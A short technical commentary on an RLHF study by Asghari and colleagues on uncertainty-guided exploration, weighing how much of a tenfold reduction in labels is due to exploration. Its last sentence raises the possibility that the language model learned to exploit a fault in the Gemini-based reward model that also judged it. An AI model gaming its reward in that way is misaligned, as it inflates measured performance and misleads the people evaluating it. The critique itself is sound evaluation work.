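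The tenfold reduction in labels is not due to exploration alone. Unlike offline learning, the full method also collects answers from the latest model, updates far more often and adds a small positive number to the training signal for each answer. Asghari and colleagues call this number an affirmative nudge, and without it the performance of online learning eventually collapsed. Plain online learning shares these three features but does not choose uncertain pairs, so comparing it with the full method comes close to isolating exploration. The full method also has a larger reward head, but a larger head did not help the other procedures. The full method's learning curve is clearly ahead of plain online learning's, but Asghari and colleagues report the reduction in labels only against offline learning. The part due to exploration must therefore be less than tenfold, but they don't quantify it.

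This is still better evidence for uncertainty-guided exploration than SEIKO's experiments, because the greedy baseline is strong and the researchers tuned each procedure separately. The main weakness is that the feedback came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of people, and this model generated its choices from the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes. The same model also judged the final answers, so the measured win rate would go up if the language model learned to exploit a fault in the reward model.
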